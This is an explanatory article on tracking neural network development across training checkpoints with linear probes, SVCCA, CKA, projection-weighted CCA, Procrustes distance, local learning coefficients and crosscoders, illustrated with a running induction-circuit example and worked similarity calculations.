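# Probes, representational similarity, learning coefficients and crosscoders as ways to track how a neural network develops

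## What is measured when a network is tracked through training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers. Most research on the insides of networks examines them after training. A smaller body of work, developmental interpretability, examines the training run to explain how the finished network came to be the way it is. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the first approach to anatomy and the second to embryology.

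Supervised probes, similarity scores, the local learning coefficient and crosscoders are four ways to track a network through training. They take different inputs and measure different properties, so results from two of them can seem to conflict for the same training run without either being wrong.

### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a passage opens with "Dorothea Lanyon opened the letter" and some lines later reaches "Dorothea" again. A human reader expects "Lanyon". Early in training, a small model's predictions reflect little more than which words are common, so it might predict "was" or "and". A better-trained model can use the earlier occurrence to predict "Lanyon", even if that name never came up in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*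 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, represents the pattern with letters, where A B C A B is followed by C.

The model computes its prediction in layers. Each layer uses its own weights to combine the numbers from the layer before, and the results are the layer's activations. When the model runs on different passages, its activations change but its weights stay fixed.

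In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two heads are enough to predict "Lanyon" after the second "Dorothea". A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's activations, so the activations at "Lanyon" record that "Dorothea" came just before. A head in a later layer matches the second "Dorothea" to that record and copies "Lanyon" forward as the prediction. Such heads form an induction circuit. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked one as it formed in a model with about three million weights.

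Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can study the run afterwards. Each checkpoint is a working network that anyone with a copy can run on any text to get the activations and predictions the model would have produced at that point in training. Some developers publish their checkpoints. For example, Pythia, a family of language models that many of these studies use, was trained on public text and comes with intermediate checkpoints.

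If a change begins and ends between two checkpoints, researchers can later observe only its outcome. One remedy is to save checkpoints more often early in training, when a network tends to change fastest. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) describes a schedule that starts with a checkpoint every 100 steps and slows to one every 25,000 by the end of a million-step run, for a total of 222 checkpoints.

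A layer's response to a single passage shows little about what the layer does. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines the representation of a neuron, one of the numbers a layer outputs, as its responses to a fixed set of inputs. To extend this to a whole layer, one can run the model on a thousand passages and record the activations in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. That matrix is the layer's representation at that checkpoint. If the passages stay the same at the next checkpoint, the rows of the two matrices correspond.

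### Why the loss curve can hide change

Researchers usually track a training run by its loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss curve plots the average loss over many tokens against training steps, and it falls smoothly for most of a run.

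The averaging is one reason to distrust that smoothness. If the model learns to continue repeated names over a short stretch of training, its loss on the second "Lanyon" drops steeply. But repeated names make up a small share of ordinary text, and the loss on other tokens is falling at the same time for other reasons, so the average loss curve barely bends. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this is common, and that many abrupt improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Looking at tokens one by one helps only in part, because predicting a single token well may take several skills that the model learned at different times.

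A second problem is that the loss depends only on the network's outputs, which slicing the data more finely would not fix. The head that marks each token with its predecessor could form well before the head that uses those marks, and the predictions might hardly change in the meantime. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that a computation moves from some parts of a network to others while the predictions stay much the same. A flat stretch of the loss curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing inside the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on probing, made the related practical point that probes can expose faults in a network that loss and error alone might not reveal.

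### What each method takes and what it asks

All four methods work on saved checkpoints, so researchers can apply them after training has finished.

| Method | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | One layer's activations, with a label for each example | Is this named property readable from the layer? |
| SVCCA and CKA | Two sets of activations on the same inputs | How much has the layer's representation changed? |
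| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | Weights, data and the loss | Has the geometry of the loss near these weights changed? |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several checkpoints on the same inputs | Which features have appeared, stayed or gone? |

A probe is a small model that learns, from labelled examples, to predict a property from a network's activations. For the Lanyon model, the property might be "this token has already occurred in the passage". A researcher labels each token yes or no, trains the probe on the activations at those tokens, and tests it on passages it was not trained on. Repeating this at every checkpoint produces a curve that tracks only that property.

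SVCCA and CKA do not require the researcher to choose a property to look for. Each compares two representations and returns a score between 0 and 1, and researchers often use them to compare every checkpoint with the final one. Comparing the two matrices entry by entry would be misleading because a network can hold the same information distributed differently across its neurons. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem by finding the combinations of neurons in one representation that correlate most with combinations in the other. SVCCA first applies a singular value decomposition, which lets the researcher discard directions along which the activations hardly vary, and then runs CCA. CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, measures how far passages that produce similar activations at one checkpoint also do so at another. Both methods measure only how similar the representations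 are, so a low score between two checkpoints of the Lanyon model would be consistent with the arrival of an induction circuit, but also with many other changes.

The LLC concerns the weights and the loss, and doesn't use activations directly. If each possible setting of the weights is a place on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there, training moves the network downhill and the LLC describes the terrain around a checkpoint. When the weights can vary in many ways without changing the loss, the terrain is highly degenerate and the LLC is low. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, treat a low value as the sign of a simpler network. To estimate the LLC, they disturb the weights at random, keep them close to the checkpoint, and record how far the loss rises on average. The LLC also depends on the data, so changing the text can change the value even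 when the network is the same.

Crosscoders work at the level of single features. A feature here is a direction in activation space that is active on only a few inputs. In the Lanyon model, for example, one feature might be active on surnames and little else. The older tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild one checkpoint's activations from a handful of active features at a time. If a separate autoencoder is trained on each checkpoint, feature 212 in one has no particular connection to feature 212 in the next, which makes it hard to follow a feature through training.

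In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) instead trained a single crosscoder on two or three checkpoints together. The crosscoder has one shared list of features, and each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint. If a feature's direction has almost no length at the early checkpoint and a substantial length at the later one, that suggests the feature appeared in between. The same approach can work on weights. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to a language model's final weight matrix, which turns activations into predictions, so they did not need to run any text through the model.

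### What "label-free" means

SVCCA, CKA, the LLC and crosscoders are label-free in the sense that nobody has to annotate examples with the property being studied, such as which tokens are repeats, before running them. The LLC still needs the loss, which depends on having correct answers. For a language model, the text already contains them, because the correct answer is the next token, while for an image classifier they are the class labels that people supplied for training.

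A person still has to interpret the output. Hoogland and colleagues call the LLC an "unsupervised" alternative to purpose-built measures (the quotation marks are theirs), but they add that someone must still interpret any change it reveals. To do so, they used separate measurements designed for each model they trained. Bayazit and colleagues described their features by looking at the passages that activated each one most strongly.

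Labels can also come in when researchers choose what to compare. The same team used scores on grammar tests to help decide which checkpoints to compare. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) compared a language model with taggers, which are separate networks trained to predict categories such as part of speech. The comparison could run on unannotated text, but training the taggers required labels.

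The main advantage of label-free methods is perhaps that, unlike probes, they don't require anyone to think of a property first. The labelling effort they save may be small, since a few lines of code could mark every repeated token in a corpus. But if the Lanyon model relied on some intermediate quantity that nobody had thought to label, no one would train a probe for it, while a label-free method might still indicate when something changed.

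### Information that is present, readable or used

A successful probe shows that information is readable, but it doesn't show that the network has just acquired the information or that the network uses it.

The presence of information in a network means very little by itself, because the information may be too hard to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's classical theory of information, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To everybody else they are close to useless. The passage about Dorothea Lanyon likewise contains the evidence for the second "Lanyon" before any layer has processed it. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with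 V-Usable Information* (2021), learned representations cannot hold more Shannon information about the answer than the input does, but they can hold more usable information. Even an untrained transformer passes forward randomly mixed traces of earlier tokens. The earlier "Dorothea" may well be recoverable from those traces in principle, though a simple probe would struggle to recover it.

Whether a property is readable therefore depends on the probe, and any claim that it is readable needs to specify the kind of probe. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so its success suggests that the information can be extracted with little further processing. If it fails, the information may still be there in another form. A larger probe can extract more, but some of the result then comes from the probe's own computation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*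 (2020) acknowledges that "ease of extraction" is hard to define, and that counting a probe's layers does not resolve the difficulty.

A network uses information if its behaviour depends on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that networks encode some properties incidentally, without needing them for the task. For example, the Lanyon model's activations might make it easy to tell whether a token has a capital letter, even if no later layer uses that information. Finding out requires an intervention, which means removing the information from the activations, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the prediction changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies this test to models of nested brackets, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies it to a probe for true and false statements. A change in the prediction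 is good evidence that the network uses the information, provided the removal did not damage something else. If the prediction stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route.

The model must also learn its readout, the matrix that turns the last activations into predictions. He et al. call information "available" once a linear probe can decode it and "natively expressed" once the model's own readout scores the correct answer highest. Partway through training, the activations after "The keys to the cabinet" may already encode that the subject is plural while the readout still scores "is" above "are". Someone who watched only the outputs would date the learning too late. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) makes a similar distinction but calls information "used" if the model's own readout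 can extract it from a layer. This is a weaker sense of "used" than the one above, because the readout might extract information from a middle layer even if removing that information would not change the final prediction.

The label-free methods also differ on this point. SVCCA and CKA respond to changes in activations whether or not anything later in the network depends on those changes. The LLC responds only to what affects the loss. If some weights only produce information that no later layer uses, varying them doesn't change the loss, so they add nothing to the coefficient. A crosscoder learns whatever features help it reconstruct the activations, whether or not the network uses them, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how much switching off each feature would change the model's preference for the correct answer.

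## How probes track a labelled property across checkpoints

### From labels to a curve

To find out when the Lanyon model's activations begin to show that a token has already occurred, a researcher runs the same labelled passages through every checkpoint and saves every layer's activations. The researcher then trains a new probe for each layer at each checkpoint, keeping the model's weights fixed. Each probe's accuracy on held-out passages gives one point on that layer's curve of accuracy across checkpoints.

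For a yes-or-no label, the usual probe is logistic regression. Let hᵢ be the activations for example i, and let yᵢ be +1 for yes and −1 for no. Training chooses a weight vector w and an offset b to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The sum is small when w·hᵢ + b has the right sign and is far from zero. The penalty keeps w short, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidents of the training examples. For a numerical property, such as how many tokens ago the name appeared, ridge regression minimises the squared error instead:

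(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The choice of λ can distort a probe's curve across checkpoints. A fixed penalty constrains the probe more when activations vary little, and the scale of a layer's activations can change during training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found this effect when they probed an image model for the positions of objects. With a fixed penalty, the probe explained 88% of the variance in position for the trained model and 33% for an untrained copy. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the figure for the untrained copy rose to 66%. Much of the apparent benefit of training had come from fixing the penalty, so it is safer to choose λ separately at each checkpoint.

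The test examples also have to differ enough from the training examples. If "The keys to the cabinet" is in one set and "The keys to the drawer" is in the other, a probe can succeed by memorizing the label for "keys". He et al. therefore put prompts that share a noun in the same set.

### Retrained and frozen probes

A probe retrained at every checkpoint tests whether the property is readable, whichever direction in activation space encodes it. The alternative is to train a probe at one checkpoint, freeze it, and apply it to the others, where it stays accurate only if they encode the property in roughly the same way.

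In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested a frozen probe and a retrained probe on the same checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on code. The model came from OLMo, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. They probed for the right answer. Both probes started at an accuracy of 0.864, and the frozen probe fell to 0.714 while the retrained probe fell to 0.792. The frozen probe was clearly out of date, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating the difference between the two drops as the part due to a change in how the model encodes the answer. A retrained linear probe can also lose accuracy because the information has moved into a form that no linear probe can read.

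Another option is to compare the retrained probes with each other. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) did this for nine language tasks on checkpoints of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when scores rose fastest, the probes' directions turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. Late in training they still turned by 5° to 20°, although scores on many tasks had levelled off. Some of that turning may be noise, since several directions can separate the same examples about equally well.

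How quickly a frozen probe fails seems to depend on the property it predicts and the token position it uses. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), probes trained on base models still worked after post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) at the tokens of the text being judged. They worked less well at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes nonlinear probes that predict benchmark performance. One probe trained at step 400,000 of an 8-billion-parameter model still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

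*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes used as safety filters. After a model update, retraining the probe changed its AUROC by a median of at most 0.01, but the frozen probe's threshold no longer gave the target false-alarm rate. A drop in a frozen probe's accuracy may therefore mean only that its threshold needs adjusting. Plotting AUROC beside accuracy would show whether that is the case.

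### Baselines

A probe often scores well above chance at step 0, before the model has been trained. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave models nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations at one of them, and trained a probe to identify which one. On an untrained OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing, because the random weights carried a trace of the added vector forward to the end of the prompt, where the probe read it. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, accuracy was 98.3%. Measuring the gain from training against chance, rather than against the 37.2% at step 0, would overstate it.

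In language tasks, memorisation is another likely cause of the untrained score. An untrained network gives each word a fixed random vector, so a probe can memorise which words are usually nouns. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes for parts of speech scored above 60% on untrained models.

Researchers can also train the probe on shuffled labels. It should then score at chance, and a higher score suggests a fault such as overlap between the training and test sets. In Rubin and colleagues' untrained model, the shuffled score was 11.3%, which is good evidence that the 37.2% was real. But shuffling doesn't reveal whether a probe has memorised words, because it breaks the link between a word and its label. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test for this memorisation. Each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed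 only by recognising words and remembering their labels. If it does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the representation.

Another baseline trains a classifier on the words alone, without using the network. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for four datasets of paired sentences, and probes OLMo-2 1B on the same pairs every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. In one dataset, the two sentences differ by one morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In another, the words are mild and the moral difference depends on context, such as whether someone lied to protect a brother or to humiliate him.

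| Dataset | Accuracy from words alone | First checkpoint at 70% probe accuracy | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning from context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical errors | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The four datasets are in exactly the same order in the second and third columns, so the third column may reflect only how much each dataset's words reveal about the label, not the order in which the model learned four skills. The dates are also imprecise. For moral meaning from context, the 70% mark falls anywhere from step 4,000 to step 7,000, depending on the random split of the data.

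To test whether probes could detect more than vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson trained them on three types of sentence from the context dataset and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the words that indicated the label. On the finished model, the probes scored 85%, against 60% for a classifier that used only the words. Across the early checkpoints, scores on the same test rose from 55% at step 0 to about 82% by step 9,000. This curve is much better evidence that the model had learned to encode something beyond vocabulary.

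Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, accept that some of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They argue that this matters little when comparing absolute scores from probes of equal capacity on representations of equal size, because the difference between two scores should then reflect the representations. This reasonably supports comparing points along one curve, since a layer has the same number of neurons at every checkpoint. It doesn't justify comparing curves for different datasets, and the problem with fixed penalties shows that even identical probes can put one representation at a disadvantage.

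### What checkpoint studies have found

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, for a million steps and probed it with linear classifiers during training. In the eighth layer, scores for parts of speech and phrase types rose quickly over the first 100,000 steps and then levelled off. The score for semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked near step 150,000 and then fell slightly. Layers nearest the output started with lower scores than those nearest the input, overtook them, and later declined. A falling score in one layer therefore doesn't show that the network has lost the information, since other layers may still hold it.

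Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa, another descendant of BERT, and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. The input to each linear probe was a mix of all the layers, with weights learned by the probe. Such a probe can still detect information that moves from one layer to another, but its accuracy doesn't show that the information has moved. On linguistic tasks, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on random word vectors and on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors.

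Liu and colleagues also ran tests that needed no classifier, such as checking whether the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher score than an ungrammatical one. Performance on most of these tests improved at least as fast as the probe scores, so the probes alone are unlikely to have produced the early rise.

The early plateau in probe accuracy has become a problem for studies of current models. In OLMo-2 1B, the accuracy of the probe for moral words, averaged over all 16 layers, reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000. A probe near its ceiling can't measure further improvement, so the plateau is poor evidence that the representation had stopped changing.

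Reblitz-Richardson tried to fix this by adding random noise to the activations and recording how much it took to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. This tolerance fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which seemed to show a large change that the accuracy curve had missed. But the same noise disturbs small activations more than large ones. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations, the tolerance hardly moved (13.8 to 15.0), which suggests the accuracy curve had missed little change of this kind.

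Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. The codelength is short when a simple probe predicts the labels well. For parts of speech, it kept falling after the ordinary score had levelled off, so the information was still becoming easier to extract.

### How linear directions form

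A linear probe generalises well when a property has the same direction in different contexts. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out how such directions develop in a simple case. Their inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a shape direction for red inputs, and the same subtraction for blue inputs gives another. The cosine α of the angle between these directions is 1 if they point the same way.

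If a researcher trains a shape probe on red examples and tests it on blue ones, its error rate is roughly Φ(−αd/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle is d, α is the fraction of that distance that lies along the probe's direction, and σ is the spread of blue examples along the same direction. When α is 0, the error rate is 50%, however large d is.

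For a two-layer network without nonlinearities, Yang and colleagues solved the equations of training exactly. By the end of training, α settles at

α = (1 − √(xy)) / (1 + √(xy))

where x and y are the ratios of noise to signal in the inputs and in the target outputs. Signal means variation that separates squares from circles whatever their colour, and noise means variation tied to particular combinations of shape and colour. If x is 0.4 and y is 0.1, α settles at about 0.67. If either is free of noise, α settles at 1.

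If xy is below 1 and α starts below its final value, α rises above it and then falls back to it. With smaller initial weights, α gets closer to 1 and stays near it longer. So a probe's accuracy in a new context could rise and later fall even though the network still separates squares from circles perfectly well.

Small image networks behaved as the theory predicts when Yang and colleagues varied the initial weights and the depth. The evidence for language models is weaker. The theory assumes that the readout is always the best one for the current activations, but He and colleagues found that early in training, language models' readouts lag behind what probes can decode. Yang and colleagues argue that the main behaviour still occurs with a slower readout. Their experiment on Gemma 4, a Google language model, tested a related prediction about nonlinearities on a fully trained model, so it provides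 no evidence about timing.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tracked when a small transformer came to represent truth during training. Each training text made two statements, either both true or both filled in at random. The model memorised the individual facts within a few steps, but true and false statements became linearly separable only over a longer stretch. This separation helped the model because a false first statement meant that the second was unreliable too. A probe for truth would therefore show when the statements became separable, which was later than when the model learned the facts.

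### Whether a successful probe shows a linear representation

Kutluozen and colleagues argue that high probe accuracy can come from two very different representations. In one, the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, the network computes so many nonlinear functions of its inputs that some weighted sum of neurons happens to match the property, while most of the variation is unrelated to it. A wide enough random network will produce the second kind of representation for almost any smooth property. In their simulation, a linear probe could recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 neurons wide.

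To tell these cases apart, they ran the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the coordinates. With 1,024 neurons, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the activations of an untrained network, 78% for a trained one, and 99% for one trained with a penalty on large weights. Ordinary probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from all three networks.

They also tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawn scenes. The positions of people and animals predicted 18% of the variance in its activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy. When they trained a probe on scenes in one visual style and tested it on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Training evidently added structure that a random network lacks, but the positions were far from dominating the representation.

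So a successful linear probe is weak evidence of a linear representation in this strong sense. The backward test, though, can understate how linearly a property is represented, because the property can have a clean direction of its own and still account for little of the variance, particularly if it is rarely active. Kutluozen and colleagues compared finished models with untrained ones, and the same tests could be run at the checkpoints in between.

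### Properties nobody labelled and information nobody uses

A probe can track only a property that someone has labelled, and the labels may fit a different property just as well. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed models on a task in which the contents of boxes change. Their probes recovered the contents as first stated with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current contents with only 0.00 to 0.29. If they had tested only boxes whose contents never changed, the probes would have seemed to show that the models tracked the current contents.

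A rising probe curve also does not show that the model has begun to use the information. When Rubin and colleagues' probe reached 98.3%, the model's answers about which sentence they had disturbed were still at chance. By the end of base training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, though the probe's score had barely changed. Even then, the model may have relied on something other than the information the probe read.

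Interventions can help show whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. When Pythia-1.4B gave a wrong answer about which task went with a name, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed its activations towards the answer that their probe had decoded. This corrected 56 of 298 errors at step 8,000 and 174 of 271 at the final step. A random push of the same size corrected 21 at the final step, so the direction mattered. At step 8,000, pushing towards the correct answer, which the researchers knew, already corrected 239 of the 298 errors, so part of the later improvement came from the probe decoding the correct answer more often. Even so, a model that responds to a push along some direction may not use that direction without the push.

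## How SVCCA and CKA compare representations across checkpoints

SVCCA and CKA measure change in a layer as a whole, unlike a probe. Both compare two matrices, X and Y, which hold the layer's activations at two checkpoints. Each matrix has a row for each of the same n inputs and a column for each neuron. The researcher first subtracts each column's mean so that the scores depend on how activations differ between inputs, not on their average level.

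### SVCCA step by step

Raghu and colleagues treat each column as a vector with n entries. All weighted sums of a layer's columns form a subspace, and SVCCA compares the two checkpoints' subspaces instead of matching individual neurons.

SVCCA begins with a singular value decomposition of each activation matrix, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along each one. It then keeps the fewest directions that together hold 99% of the variance. The paper's appendix instead applies the 99% rule to the sum of the singular values, which can keep a different number of directions because variance depends on the squares of those values. Raghu and colleagues regard most of the discarded directions as noise. In an image classifier's 512-neuron layer, keeping only the top 25 directions found by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all 512.

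CCA then looks for a weighted sum of the directions kept from X and a weighted sum of those kept from Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. The next-best pair, which must be uncorrelated with the first, gives ρ₂, and so on until the smaller set of directions runs out. With m₁ directions kept from X and m₂ from Y, the SVCCA score is the average correlation:

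ρ̄ = (1 / min(m₁, m₂)) Σᵢ ρᵢ

Raghu and colleagues use an example to show why SVCCA applies singular value decomposition before CCA. Suppose layer A has 50 directions, layer B has the same 50 plus 150 directions of noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 useful ones. CCA alone finds 50 perfect correlations whether it compares A with B or A with C. If the noise is weak, singular value decomposition separates the two cases by cutting B back towards 50 directions while leaving C with 200.

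The average still divides by 50 in both cases, so it is 1 in both. A layer that keeps all its old directions and adds 150 new ones can therefore score 1 against an earlier checkpoint. Plotting the number of directions SVCCA retains at each checkpoint beside the score would show the addition.

### CKA step by step

CKA compares pairs of inputs. Let K = XXᵀ, so that Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. It is large and positive when the two inputs push the layer away from its average in the same direction. Let L = YYᵀ be the same matrix for the other checkpoint. Linear CKA, the usual version, measures how closely the entries of K and L match:

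CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Up to a constant, the numerator is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), an older measure of statistical dependence. The denominator cancels the overall scale of each matrix. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out, the same score can be computed from neurons:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

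where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This form is cheaper when there are more inputs than neurons.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take four tokens from the Lanyon passages: a repeated name, a new name, a repeated ordinary word and a new ordinary word. At an early checkpoint, the layer has one active neuron, which outputs 2 for names and 0 for ordinary words. Its mean is 1, so centering turns its outputs into 1, 1, −1, −1. At a later checkpoint, that neuron is unchanged and a second neuron outputs 1 for repeated tokens and −1 for new ones. The rows of the two similarity matrices are then:

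| Input | K (early) | L (later) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0, −2 |
| New name | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 2, −2, 0 |
| Repeated word | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, −2, 2, 0 |
| New word | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −2, 0, 0, 2 |

Multiplying K and L entry by entry and adding the products gives 16. The squared entries of K sum to 16, and those of L to 32, so CKA = 16 / √(16 × 32) ≈ 0.71. The SVCCA score for the same pair is 1, because the single early direction is still present at the later checkpoint.

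### What each score ignores

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations, such as rotating them, skewing them or stretching them along some directions. SVCCA does too, as long as the transformation doesn't change which directions its SVD step keeps. CKA gives the same result after rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but other invertible linear transformations can change it.

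Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring every invertible transformation when comparing representations, because scale matters in practice. Gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance, and networks trained from different random weights tend to share their highest-variance directions. The argument for ignoring these transformations is also reasonable, since the next layer's weights could undo them and the network could compute exactly the same outputs.

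Each choice hides some differences between a layer and its earlier checkpoints. Suppose the second neuron in the example later becomes three times as strong. SVCCA still gives 1 between the two later checkpoints, while CKA gives 0.78. If the stronger signal reflects a growing reliance on repetition, SVCCA does not detect that change.

CKA has the opposite weakness. If the second neuron outputs a and −a instead of 1 and −1, CKA with the early checkpoint is 1/√(1 + a⁴), which is 0.71 when a is 1, 0.97 when a is 0.5, and 0.99995 when a is 0.1. Without noise, a linear probe could read repetition perfectly in all three cases. A CKA near 1 is therefore poor evidence that a layer has learned nothing new. Neither score changes if all of a layer's activations double in size.

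A similarity score that ignores every invertible transformation is also unreliable with small samples. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish between representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, plain CCA would usually give a trained layer and an untrained one a perfect similarity score. Removing low-variance directions helps, but only if far fewer than 1,000 remain.

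To compare the methods, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% and 15.1% for two versions of SVCCA. This gap may not carry over to language models, since all the methods did reasonably well when the same team tested transformers. SVCCA may also do better on checkpoints from one run, which share a starting point, than on the separate runs compared in this test.

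### Projection-weighted CCA and Procrustes distance

The plain average in CCA gives every direction equal weight, whether it dominates the layer or barely matters. Ari Morcos, Maithra Raghu and Samy Bengio proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) in 2018 to correct this. It uses the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ instead, where αᵢ measures how strongly the i-th direction is present in the neurons of one of the layers. Since the weights come from only one layer, swapping the layers can change the score.

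Orthogonal Procrustes distance is an older method. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the squared difference that remains:

d = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

The last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Researchers usually rescale X and Y to length 1 first, so that d lies between 0 (a perfect match) and 2. In the example, a weak second neuron lowers CKA by about a⁴/2 but produces a Procrustes distance of about a². When a is 0.1, CKA falls by about 0.00005, while the Procrustes distance is about 0.01.

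Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, recommend Procrustes distance as a compromise between CKA and PWCCA. They deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of lowest variance, until the layer's distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. They had to delete about 55% of the directions when measuring with PWCCA, about 85% with Procrustes distance, and 97% with CKA.

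PWCCA failed their other test because it scored the seventh layers of two such BERTs with different seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Changing the seed therefore affected the score more than changing the layer. CKA could distinguish layers despite the change of seed, and Procrustes distance could when the layers were at least four or five apart.

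### Reading a similarity map

Comparing every checkpoint with every other one produces a square table, which researchers usually draw as a heat map with high scores in bright colours. The diagonal is always 1. Suppose the Lanyon layer has four checkpoints at which the strength of the second neuron is 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8. The CKA map is:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
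| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Checkpoints 1 and 2 form one bright block and checkpoints 3 and 4 form another. Each block covers a period in which the layer changed little, and the edge between them marks a fast change. A layer that changes steadily produces a bright band along the diagonal that fades gradually on both sides.

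The SVCCA map of these four checkpoints would be 1 everywhere, so a uniformly bright map doesn't rule out change. Even in the CKA map, the first block doesn't show the second neuron's rise from 0 to 0.3.

Uneven checkpoint spacing can also create blocks. If a researcher saves checkpoints more often early in training, the early ones will look alike partly because little training separates them. Scaling the axes by training step avoids this.

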